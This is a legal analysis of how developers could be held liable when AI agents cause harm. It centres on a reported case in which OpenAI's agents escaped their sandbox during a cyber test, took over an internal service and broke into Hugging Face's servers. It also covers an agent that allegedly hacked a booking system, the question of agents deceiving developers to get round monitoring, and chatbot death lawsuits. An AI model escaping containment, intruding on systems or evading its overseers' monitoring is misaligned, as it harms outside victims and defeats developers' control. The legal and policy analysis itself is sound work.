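OpenAI has admitted that its agents carried out the intrusion, so Hugging Face would not have to prove who did it, which is the hardest part of many hacking cases. Hugging Face would still have to prove that reasonable care would have prevented the intrusion. The best evidence for that is OpenAI's finding that its current monitor would have raised an alert before the breach.

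Victims don't always need such detailed evidence. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Anat Lior gave the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. A court could infer fault from that event without examining the car's software. It might make a similar inference about an agent that breaks into a stranger's server, but it would be harder to say whose fault it was. Axios also reports that an Australian user asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class, and that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. The developer might have trained the model badly, or the company that turned it into an agent might have given it too much freedom. The user would share the blame if he saw what the agent was about to do and let it continue.

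Californian juries divide fault by percentages. Suppose Hugging Face proved negligence and a $4 million loss, and the jury assigned 80% of the fault to OpenAI, 15% to Hugging Face for weaknesses in its own systems, and 5% to users who had exposed their credentials. Hugging Face would bear its own 15% and could collect the other $3.4 million from OpenAI, which could then try to recover $200,000 from the users. For pain and suffering, though, each defendant pays only its own share, so an injured person can go partly unpaid if one of the defendants is insolvent.

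### Why worse conduct does not mean more compensation

The degree of fault can affect how a jury divides the loss. If the restart on 7 July led the jury to put 95% of the blame on OpenAI and 5% on Hugging Face, OpenAI would pay $3.8 million of the $4 million loss. But it could not owe more than $4 million in compensation, because that sum would restore Hugging Face to its earlier position.

A serious near miss may produce almost nothing to compensate. Suppose a test carries a 1% chance that an agent will do $1 billion of damage to a hospital network, an expected harm of $10 million. If the agent gets in but leaves without causing that damage, the hospital can claim only for its investigation and repairs. Anthropic's malicious software package ran on 15 real systems, and if each owner spent $3,000 on cleaning up, none would have much reason to hire a lawyer. The prospect of paying the full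 $1 billion if the damage occurs could still make a developer careful, provided it has enough money or insurance to pay.

### What Hugging Face asked for instead

In July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the agents' records and commit $100 million worth of computing power. According to eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M*, the computing power would support cyber defence work across the Hugging Face community. The amount requested was 25 times the invented claim above, and much of the benefit would go to people the agents never harmed. The request looks more like a contribution to public security than compensation in the legal sense.

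The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* argued that the sum makes sense if a machine escaped on its own and created a new problem for the whole field, but that OpenAI would owe only an apology if an engineer had merely misconfigured a sandbox. Negligence law comes closer to the opposite conclusion. A victim needs to prove a mistake such as a misconfigured sandbox, and OpenAI might owe nothing for an escape that nobody could have foreseen.

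OpenAI had agreed to neither request when The Next Web reported on them in late July. It did help with the investigation, give Hugging Face special access to its models for defensive work, and let the researchers from METR and Redwood study the agents' behaviour. A lawsuit would have given Hugging Face a better chance of getting the records, since American courts can order a defendant to hand over relevant evidence, though the public would not necessarily have seen it.

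Delangue said in an interview that he did not want to sue, according to *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million* (Novak, 2026). He described Hugging Face as a "tiny startup" of about 200 people that did not necessarily have the legal resources or the will. Resources became less of an obstacle in September, when Nvidia announced a $12.9 billion deal to buy the company. But Fortune (2026) lists OpenAI among Nvidia's major customers, so Nvidia may be even less willing to sue. Hugging Face could still change its mind, because the CFAA allows two years to sue and California's statute allows three.

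### The EU's new product liability rules

Individuals in Europe will soon be able to claim compensation more easily. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Developers are liable for harm caused by their defective products, even if they were careful. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. Victims can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data.

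The directive also helps victims who cannot examine how an AI system works. Once a victim presents a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the developer refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that the product was probably defective or that a defect probably caused the harm. The court then presumes the defect or the causal link, and the developer has to rebut it.

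Only natural persons, meaning people rather than companies, can claim under the directive. A family could claim if an agent wiped its photo collection, but a company that lost its customer database could not. Hugging Face therefore could not have claimed even if the intrusion had happened in Paris in 2027. A developer also has a defence if it never put the product on the market or into service. That defence might cover the experimental model behind most of the July attack, whoever the victim was.

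In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have been more useful to companies, because it would have helped any victim, including a company, to obtain evidence and prove causation in fault-based claims. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European company in Hugging Face's position therefore has to rely on its own country's negligence law.

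### Caps and waivers in terms of service

A customer may have agreed in advance to accept very little compensation. OpenAI's consumer terms in 2025 limited its total liability to $100 or the amount the customer had paid for the service over the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Someone paying $20 a month for ChatGPT could recover at most $240 under that cap, whatever the loss. Anthropic's consumer terms were similar but counted only six months of payments.

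A finding of gross negligence can greatly increase compensation, even though it does not change the size of the loss. The case over the drowning at the Santa Barbara summer camp established that a release in California generally cannot cover gross negligence. If a customer lost $500,000 of work because of a developer's extreme carelessness, the finding could raise the payment from $240 to the full $500,000. It is less settled whether gross negligence defeats every cap as it does a complete release. New York's highest court ruled in *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992) that it defeats both complete releases and clauses that limit damages to a nominal sum. Some contracts make an explicit exception to the cap, as OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 did for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. In its suit against the security company CrowdStrike, Delta Air Lines is alleging gross negligence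 to get past a contractual cap.

EU law is stricter about defective products, because the new directive forbids developers from limiting their liability to injured people by contract.

These terms do not bind outsiders who never agreed to them. Hugging Face did not ask OpenAI's agents to enter its servers, so a cap on claims about ChatGPT should not limit its claim, even if some of its staff had ChatGPT accounts. Developers can use contracts to limit what they owe their customers, but not what they owe the strangers whom an escaped agent is most likely to harm.

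### Deaths and injuries linked to chatbots

The most advanced compensation claims against AI companies concern conversations with AI, not escaped agents. In August 2026, Axios counted a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI, with allegations including wrongful death and mental distress. The economic loss rule does not bar claims over a death. In California, close relatives can claim for lost financial support and companionship, but not for their grief.

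Proving causation is the main difficulty. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI answered that he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help, and that he had broken the company's terms of use. A jury would have to decide whether he would probably have lived if ChatGPT had been safer. Establishing that is much harder than tracing an AI agent's actions through a server log.

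Suzanne Adams's son killed her and then himself in August 2025, and her estate alleges that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. OpenAI cannot rely on its terms of use against the estate because Adams, like Hugging Face, had not agreed to any liability cap as a customer. But the estate must persuade a court that OpenAI owed a duty to someone outside the conversation.

Megan Garcia brought the best-known early case against Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, and against Google, after her 14-year-old son died. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to continue, including the claim that the app was a defective product. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and others from Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the sums, so later families and developers have no public figure from these settlements to use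 in their own negotiations.

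## Punitive damages and their limits

Punitive damages can make a developer pay more than the loss its agent caused. American courts award them only on top of compensation, so a victim barred from compensation by the economic loss rule will not collect them either. The victim must also prove worse fault than an ordinary negligence claim requires. Legislatures and judges limit the amount, usually to some multiple of the compensation.

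### From compensation to punishment

The *Exxon Valdez* litigation shows how a court gets from one award to the other. In 1989 the tanker ran aground off Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. Its captain, Joseph Hazelwood, had left the bridge two minutes before a necessary turn. Experts estimated that his blood alcohol was about three times the legal limit for driving in most states.

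As the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), Exxon admitted negligence, so the jury first considered whether Exxon and Hazelwood had been reckless, which would expose them to punitive damages. The jurors then set the fishermen's compensation. Finally, they heard evidence about Exxon's management and chose a punitive sum, considering how reprehensible the conduct was, how much harm it did, what the defendants could afford and any mitigating facts. They awarded $5,000 against Hazelwood and $5 billion against Exxon.

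Those instructions gave the jurors no method for turning their opinion of Exxon into a dollar amount. Trial judges and appeal courts review such awards and can reduce them.

### The fault required in Texas and California

Texas allows punitive damages for gross negligence, but California does not. Section 3294 of the California Civil Code requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes both intent to injure and "despicable conduct" by a defendant who wilfully and consciously disregards other people's rights or safety.

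California and Texas are closer on punitive damages than they look, because gross negligence requires actual awareness of the risk in Texas but not in California. A California jury could therefore find that OpenAI's restart on 7 July was grossly negligent because staff failed to pass on the June warnings, and Hugging Face would still receive no punitive damages. To receive them, Hugging Face would have to prove that somebody knew another escape was probable and went ahead anyway, and that this was contemptible as well as careless.

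The Restatement definition of recklessness that the Supreme Court quoted in *Exxon* includes a person who knows the facts that make an action highly dangerous but does not realise how dangerous it is, when a reasonable person would. That could describe a manager who knew that agents had taken over an internal service but believed the repairs had solved the problem. However, neither Texas nor California would normally allow punitive damages against that manager's employer.

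California adds another condition when the defendant is a company. An officer, director or managing agent must have personally acted with malice, authorised or approved someone else's malicious act, or knowingly employed an unfit person in conscious disregard of others' safety. In *White v. Ultramar* (1999), the California Supreme Court defined managing agents as employees with substantial authority over decisions that ultimately determine corporate policy, so supervising other staff is not enough.

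This rule fits AI agents badly. An agent may choose its own target and method of attack, but it is not an officer or director and does not set company policy, so its written reasoning, however incriminating, is unlikely to satisfy section 3294. The engineers who configured the sandbox may know where it is weak, but most do not set policy either. An executive who does may have heard only that the sandbox is working again. The victim could then have excellent evidence of what the engineers knew but none that an officer, director or policymaker knew of the danger. AB 316 stops a developer from blaming the AI's autonomy, but the victim must still prove the required state of mind.

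A victim would do better to focus on general decisions about safeguards. An executive's decision not to monitor any of the company's cyber tests looks like corporate policy, which makes the executive look like a managing agent. An on-call engineer who let one test continue does not look like one. For the July restart, much would depend on whether the person who approved it set OpenAI's testing rules or only ran that test.

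The victim could also argue that the agent was like an unfit employee. Hazelwood's superiors knew he had received treatment for alcoholism, and jurors heard disputed evidence that Exxon's managers knew he had relapsed. A developer that puts an agent back to work after an escape has made a similar choice, but the argument would succeed only if a court accepted that software can be an employee.

The instruction in *Exxon* was more favorable to victims. It made the company responsible for reckless acts by anyone who supervised other employees and had authority over a particular aspect of the business. The head of a testing team would probably qualify. The Supreme Court split evenly on whether maritime law allowed such liability, so the instruction stood but set no precedent.

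The table compares the usual rules in Texas and California with those in Florida, where a jury awarded punitive damages against Tesla in 2025.

| | Texas | California | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum fault | Gross negligence, including actual awareness of the risk | Malice, oppression or fraud | Gross negligence, meaning conscious disregard of or indifference to others' safety or rights |
| Whose fault counts | Usually someone senior | An officer, director or managing agent | Managers who knowingly allowed the conduct, or the company through its own gross negligence |
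| Usual cap | Twice the economic loss plus up to $750,000 for other harm, or $200,000 if that is greater | No fixed cap | Three times the compensation, or $500,000 if that is greater |

Other states differ even more. When the Supreme Court surveyed state laws in 2008, Nebraska banned punitive damages, Virginia capped them at $350,000 and Colorado generally limited them to the amount of compensation.

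### The constitutional limits

The US Constitution limits punitive damages even in states that don't cap them. It forbids states from taking property without due process of law, and the Supreme Court interprets this as ruling out "grossly excessive" punitive damages.

The leading case concerned a paint job. Ira Gore bought a new BMW in Alabama for about $40,750 and discovered nine months later that the company had repainted it before the sale, at a cost of about $600. A jury decided that this had reduced the car's value by $4,000. It added $4 million in punitive damages, apparently by multiplying Gore's loss by the roughly 1,000 repainted cars that BMW had sold across the country. Alabama's highest court halved the award. In *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected even the remaining $2 million and gave courts three guideposts for judging such awards:

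- how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was
- how the punitive damages compare with the harm the victim suffered or was likely to suffer
- how they compare with the civil penalties for similar misconduct.

All three weighed against Gore's award. His loss was purely financial, and BMW's policy on disclosing repairs complied with the strictest state statute then in force. The award was 500 times his loss, while Alabama's maximum fine for a deceptive trade practice was $2,000. The Alabama court later reduced the award to $50,000.

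The Supreme Court came closer to setting a numerical limit in a case about car insurance. Curtis Campbell had caused a fatal crash in Utah while overtaking six vans. His insurer, State Farm, refused to settle for his policy limit of $50,000, assured him that his assets were safe, and took the case to trial. The jury awarded the victims $185,849. State Farm at first refused to pay the excess, and its lawyer suggested that the Campbells put their property up for sale. The Campbells sued State Farm, and the Utah courts awarded them $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages.

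In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a punitive award and held that few such awards will be constitutional if they are much more than nine times the compensation. When the compensation is substantial, the limit may be as low as the compensation itself. The Court thought about $1 million in punitive damages was probably right for the Campbells. Utah's highest court nevertheless awarded them about $9 million on reconsideration, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again.

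A higher ratio is possible when very bad conduct causes only a small financial loss. Later in 2003, for example, a federal appeals court upheld punitive damages of $186,000 each, 37 times their compensation of $5,000 each, for two guests whom a motel had knowingly put in a room infested with bedbugs. The exception could matter to the owners of the 15 systems that ran Anthropic's malicious software package, if each lost about $3,000. But the motel's managers knew about the bugs, whereas Anthropic says it did not know that its test was connected to the internet. Without proof of worse fault, the owners would not get punitive damages.

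Courts can also consider harm that the victim narrowly avoided. *Gore* cites an earlier case in which the Supreme Court upheld a $10 million award against the energy company TXO, partly because its scheme would have cost the victim far more if it had succeeded. This might help a hospital if an escaped agent entered its network but did no damage. However, the harm must have been likely, and a 1% chance of a $1 billion disaster probably would not qualify.

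Reprehensibility is the most important guidepost. Judges ask whether the harm was physical, whether the defendant disregarded people's health or safety, whether the victim was financially vulnerable, whether the misconduct was repeated, and whether it involved malice or deceit. Hugging Face's loss was economic, nobody has produced evidence of malice, and it is hard to portray the company as financially vulnerable when Nvidia has agreed to buy it. Hugging Face's best argument would be that the misconduct was repeated, since OpenAI resumed testing after an earlier escape. The case for punishment would be much stronger if an agent had shut down a hospital's computers.

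Hugging Face could use earlier escapes to show that OpenAI's conduct was worse, if they were similar enough. In *State Farm*, the jury heard about 20 years of the insurer's practices across the country, most of them unrelated to the Campbells' kind of claim. The Supreme Court ruled that an award cannot punish a defendant for unrelated misconduct or for harm to people outside the case. A jury therefore could not add a sum for each of the 80 losses of control that California alleges.

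### Why the Supreme Court cut Exxon's punishment

The appeal courts had already reduced Exxon's punitive damages to $2.5 billion before the case reached the Supreme Court. Because the accident happened at sea, the Court could use maritime law to set a stricter limit than the Constitution required. It limited the punitive damages to the amount of the compensation, $507.5 million. Exxon had separately paid about $3.4 billion for the clean-up, criminal penalties and settlements with governments and private parties.

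Justice David Souter, who wrote the main opinion, did not think that American juries were generally too harsh. In one large study, the median ratio of punitive damages to compensation was only 0.62, but a few very large awards pulled the mean up to 2.9. Souter also recalled that another Alabama customer had sued BMW over a repainted car and won similar compensation, but no punitive damages.

Souter considered this unfair. He thought that even someone who cared only about the consequences of breaking the law should be able to estimate the penalty beforehand, and that people who did similar damage should face similar penalties. He doubted that better instructions would make juries consistent, because experienced judges had passed very different sentences for similar crimes until guidelines gave them numbers to follow. He also rejected a fixed dollar cap, because injuries vary too much for a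 single figure and a court cannot count on getting another case in which to adjust it for inflation. He therefore chose a ratio of punitive to compensatory damages.

Souter chose a one-to-one limit because it was somewhat above the median ratio in the studies. He meant it for cases like Exxon's, where the defendant was reckless but did not act maliciously or for profit, and the damage was large and obvious. Hersch and Viscusi, in *Punitive Damages by Numbers*, object that the limit has no sound scientific basis. A median identifies the middle award, but cannot by itself show that a much higher one is excessive. Souter could partly answer this, because the studies included malicious defendants and his limit covered only less blameworthy ones. But he still had to assume that most of the unreasonable awards were above the median.

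The rule binds courts only in maritime cases, but a developer facing a large claim would cite it. The victim could reply that the developer skipped safety checks to launch sooner, and that acting for profit makes the conduct more culpable. The victim could also argue that intrusions are harder to notice than oil spills. Anthropic's earliest intrusion went undetected for months, and the Supreme Court has accepted that a higher ratio may be justified when harm is hard to detect. The economic argument for multiplying damages has the same basis.

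### The Tesla Autopilot verdict

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how these rules can apply to harm involving an automated system. In April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

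In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla, according to Marquette Law School (2025). Hoodline (2026) puts the total compensation at $129 million. Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (Insurance Journal, 2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing its total to about $243 million. Tesla had earlier refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million, Fortune (2025) reported.

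The ratio of punitive damages to compensation depends on which compensation figure a court uses. The punitive damages are 4.7 times Tesla's own share but only about 1.6 times the victims' total loss. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla claims a pre-trial agreement caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. A cap based on Tesla's share would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million, while a cap based on the total loss would be $387 million, too high to reduce the award.

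Judge Beth Bloom upheld the whole verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, listed the case as pending. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that the jury blamed mainly the driver. However, a company can behave very badly and still be responsible for only a third of an accident. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the appeal court to reverse the verdict, or at least apply Florida's statutory cap of three to one. They argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation.

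Another Florida case against Tesla also arose from a fatal 2019 crash, but in February 2025 the Florida District Court of Appeal (2025) barred Jeremy Banner's estate from seeking punitive damages because it had not shown the required level of negligence. Capriel (2025), in *Tesla Wins Punitive Damages Appeal In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*, explained that Banner's widow had failed to prove that Tesla likely knew its self-driving feature would cause death or serious injury. The evidence and the courts were different, so both results may be right. Still, with punitive damages ranging from nothing to $200 million, a company would have had little basis for predicting its punishment.

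An AI developer whose agent escapes may be less able than Tesla to share the blame. Nobody outside OpenAI was supervising the agents that attacked Hugging Face. If OpenAI had to pay most of the compensation, any cap on punitive damages based on its share would also be higher.

### A $2 million loss at three ratios

Suppose again that an escaped agent wipes a database that costs $2 million to restore, and that the developer's annual revenue is $20 billion (an invented figure). The table shows what the developer would pay if a court allowed punitive damages of one, four or nine times the loss.

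| Ratio | Punitive damages | Total with compensation | Share of annual revenue | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | $2 million | $4 million | 0.02% | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 4 to 1 | $8 million | $10 million | 0.05% | 4 hours 23 minutes |
| 9 to 1 | $18 million | $20 million | 0.1% | 8 hours 46 minutes |

Texas would normally cap the punitive damages at $4 million, because the loss is purely economic. California has no fixed cap, but even the highest award in the table, $20 million, is less than nine hours of the developer's revenue. An award of that size could bankrupt a start-up.

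A court cannot fix this just by charging richer defendants more. Juries may consider a defendant's finances, and in California the victim must present evidence of them. In *State Farm*, the Utah court justified the $145 million award partly by the insurer's wealth and partly by its estimated chance of being punished, at most one in every 50,000 cases. But the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that wealth cannot justify an otherwise unconstitutional award, and that the low chance of punishment had little to do with the Campbells' own harm.

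Punitive damages seriously threaten a large developer only when the underlying loss is large. If the agent did $1 billion of damage to a hospital network, even a one-to-one ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would bring the total to $2 billion, or 10% of the developer's annual revenue. Gabriel Weil has proposed using punitive damages to deter uninsurable AI catastrophes, but *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) warns that this may be unconstitutional.

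### Punitive damages in Europe

Most European courts do not award punitive damages for negligence, however gross. In *Exxon*, the US Supreme Court noted that they were unavailable in France, Germany, Austria and Switzerland. England allows them in only three situations: oppressive or unconstitutional conduct by government officials, wrongs from which the defendant expected to gain more than it would have to pay in compensation, and cases in which a statute expressly authorises them. The rule on profitable wrongs might cover a developer that calculated that compensating its victims would cost less than delaying a launch, but it would not cover one that never thought about its victims.

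English awards are also small. In 1997 the Court of Appeal suggested a maximum of £50,000 in claims against the police, and thought punitive damages should rarely exceed three times the compensation.

A victim who wins punitive damages in the United States may have trouble collecting them abroad. German and Italian courts have refused to enforce such awards as contrary to public policy, although Italy's highest court relaxed its position in 2017. Such refusals could protect a European developer with few assets in the United States, but they would hardly protect OpenAI or Anthropic, which have plenty of assets there.

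## Regulatory fines that AI companies face

A regulator can fine a developer even if no victim can win damages. Hugging Face, for example, might recover little in court because of the economic loss rule, but a civil penalty usually depends on a breach of a statute, not on anyone's loss. Legislatures limit these fines to a fixed cap, a sum for each violation, or a share of the company's annual revenue.

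A large developer can face a much larger fine when the limit is a percentage of turnover rather than a fixed sum. According to press reports, OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13.1 billion. The maximum fine for one violation of California's main AI safety law, $1 million, equals about 40 minutes of that revenue. A fine of 3% of turnover, the usual limit for developers of general-purpose models under EU law, equals about 11 days of revenue.

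### Fixed caps in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, for instance because a model carries out a cyberattack without human oversight or evades its developer's control.

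The penalty section of California's SB 53, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation. A large developer can be fined for failing to publish or submit a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report a critical safety incident or failing to follow its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue. The amount depends on the "severity of the violation", but the section does not mention negligence, gross negligence or intent. A court would probably consider deliberate concealment more severe than an accidental failure to file a document, but the maximum is the same for both. Fault is more clearly relevant to false statements, because the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) exempts those that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

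None of these fines is for causing harm. If an agent destroyed a hospital's records, the developer would owe a fine under SB 53 only for failing to report it or to follow the framework. This is deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as a way of generating evidence for future policy. The law lets companies design their own safety practices and gives government bodies the power to check their claims.

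This approach is weak because each developer writes the rules it can be fined for breaking. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber risk. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work independently for long periods. The company believed that this model could not, but admitted it had no definitive test. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

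The penalty gives developers a reason to promise less, because a vague promise is harder to break than a precise one. SB 53 limits this somewhat by listing ten subjects that every large developer's framework must address and requiring the developer to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. But it does not set a minimum standard of containment.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk (2026). The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the Act does not expressly raise the fine for greater fault. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* also describes a separate penalty of $1,000 a day for operating without a current disclosure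 statement. A developer that ignored this requirement for a year would owe $365,000, plus the fees it should have paid.

Both states had considered much higher limits. New York's original maximums were $10 million and $30 million. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, late amendments to SB 53 also reduced its maximum from $10 million. Even a $30 million fine would have been small for OpenAI, equal to about 20 hours of its 2025 revenue.

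Neither cap limits the total fine. If a large developer failed to report 80 incidents as SB 53 requires, California could seek up to $80 million. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but its penalty section applies only to those with revenue above $500 million.

### Whether SB 53 covered the Hugging Face intrusion

California concluded that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers have to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

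That explanation is slightly too simple, because SB 53 has another category of critical safety incident that does not require any injury. A developer must report a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law excludes only deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exclusion might not have applied.

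California would still have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, when they may just have gone unnoticed. It would also have had to show that their behaviour increased the risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The state's conclusion is reasonable, but not the only possible one.

A duty to report the attack would have made little difference to what OpenAI owed. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, and OpenAI disclosed the attack almost as soon as it realised that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's responders had discovered the earlier takeover of an internal service on 5 July. If that takeover had been reportable, California's deadline would have been 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. New York's law gives developers only 72 hours. If it had been in force and had covered the takeover, OpenAI would have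 had to tell the state by 8 July, three days before its agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. It proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potentially serious incidents, defined as conduct that could get past an outsider's security controls and compromise confidential information. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. The proposed definition would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but it would not obviously cover agents that took over OpenAI's own research cluster, even though that is a warning sign of worse incidents.

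The proposal could also help OpenAI against its competitors. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, said smaller developers would struggle to afford the extra staff and technology, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary. Lawmakers could address much of his objection by applying the new duties only to developers above the existing $500 million revenue threshold. OpenAI's reported request concerned the law's scope, not the size of its penalties.

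California might already have had another way to use SB 53. A large developer's framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that models get around oversight. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which sounds much like a breach of a framework. But the complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its cover, not SB 53. Under these older laws, the state need not connect the failure to a catastrophic risk, and the unfair competition law has its own way of calculating fines.

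### Fines for each violation

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and allows a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation. Rijo reports that the state is seeking this penalty from each defendant. The defendants are the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it oversees. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) gives the same figure for each proven violation.

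The law does not require gross negligence to impose a penalty. A court setting the amount considers the seriousness, persistence and duration of the misconduct, the number of violations, whether they were wilful, and the defendant's assets. Wilfulness could therefore raise a penalty from, say, $500 per violation to the maximum of $2,500, after which the total can increase only with the number of violations.

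Nobody knows yet what a court would count. The table shows the maximum fine under four possible counting methods, using figures that OpenAI, Hugging Face, the state or the outside researchers have published.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum per defendant | Maximum for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each outside organisation the agents entered in July | 5 | $12,500 | $25,000 |
| Each loss of control alleged by the state | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
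| Each agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| Each event in Hugging Face's attack log | 17,000 | $42.5 million | $85 million |

The highest total is 3,400 times the lowest, although OpenAI's fault and Hugging Face's loss are the same in every row. Counting log events would be especially odd, because the developer of a clumsy agent that needed 1,000 commands to break into a server would be fined 1,000 times as much as the developer of a skilled agent that needed only one. If losses of control were counted instead, OpenAI could argue that an agent misbehaving within OpenAI's own network is not an unfair practice towards anybody, since the state describes only some of these losses as attacks on outsiders.

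### How California courts count

Californian judges have no single formula for counting violations. In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the California Supreme Court counted each deceived customer as one violation, rather than each lie. Later courts have adapted the count to the type of violation, the number of victims and how often the defendant repeated the conduct.

*People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022) shows how large fines can be when they are charged per violation. California sued Johnson & Johnson and its subsidiary Ethicon over pelvic mesh, a surgical implant for treating incontinence and organ prolapse. The trial judge found that the companies had misled doctors and patients about serious risks. By counting the deceptive marketing communications they had circulated in California, the judge found 153,351 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and 121,844 of the state's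 false advertising law. The judge fined the companies $1,250 per violation, half the maximum, for a total of about $344 million.

The Court of Appeal accepted most of this count but reduced the total to about $302 million. It removed the penalties for unrecorded conversations between sales representatives and doctors, because the state had not proved what the representatives said.

The decision suggests that California's allegations about OpenAI's public statements could bring larger penalties than its allegations about the attack. The state alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it tested its models in secure sandboxes with robust monitoring. If the state proved that these assurances were misleading and reached 100,000 Californians, and a court counted each recipient as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $250 million per defendant. That is nearly six times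 the maximum for 17,000 log events. The state would need good evidence of what each group of people saw and that it was likely to deceive them. But OpenAI keeps records of what it publishes, and ChatGPT reaches more than 900 million people a week, according to the complaint.

This way of counting suits a misleading advertisement, where every recipient is a potential victim, but it is a poor measure of careless containment. A developer that published many reassuring statements could owe hundreds of millions of dollars for a minor escape, while one that said little about its testing could owe very little for a disaster.

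### Florida's higher rate and its definition of wilful

Florida sued five OpenAI entities and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, before the intrusion into Hugging Face. The case concerns ChatGPT's effects on users, including children and people who later committed suicide or murder. The ten claims include unfair and deceptive practices, negligence, gross negligence and strict liability (PPC Land, 2026).

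Florida's consumer protection law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, four times California's rate. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) points out that the law's definition of "wilful" includes cases where a company "should have known" it was treating people unfairly or misleading them, which is the language of ordinary negligence. A careless company can therefore owe the full $10,000, even though it would owe no punitive damages in Florida without at least gross negligence.

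Florida's separate claim of gross negligence could lead to damages, but it does not raise this maximum civil penalty because the claim is based on common law, the rules that judges have developed through their decisions.

How a court counts violations matters as much in Florida as in California. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT and that OpenAI unlawfully collects their data. The maximum fine would be $200 million if a court counted 20,000 children as one violation each, but $10,000 if it treated OpenAI's failure to check users' ages as a single violation.

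### Why the FTC usually cannot fine a first offence

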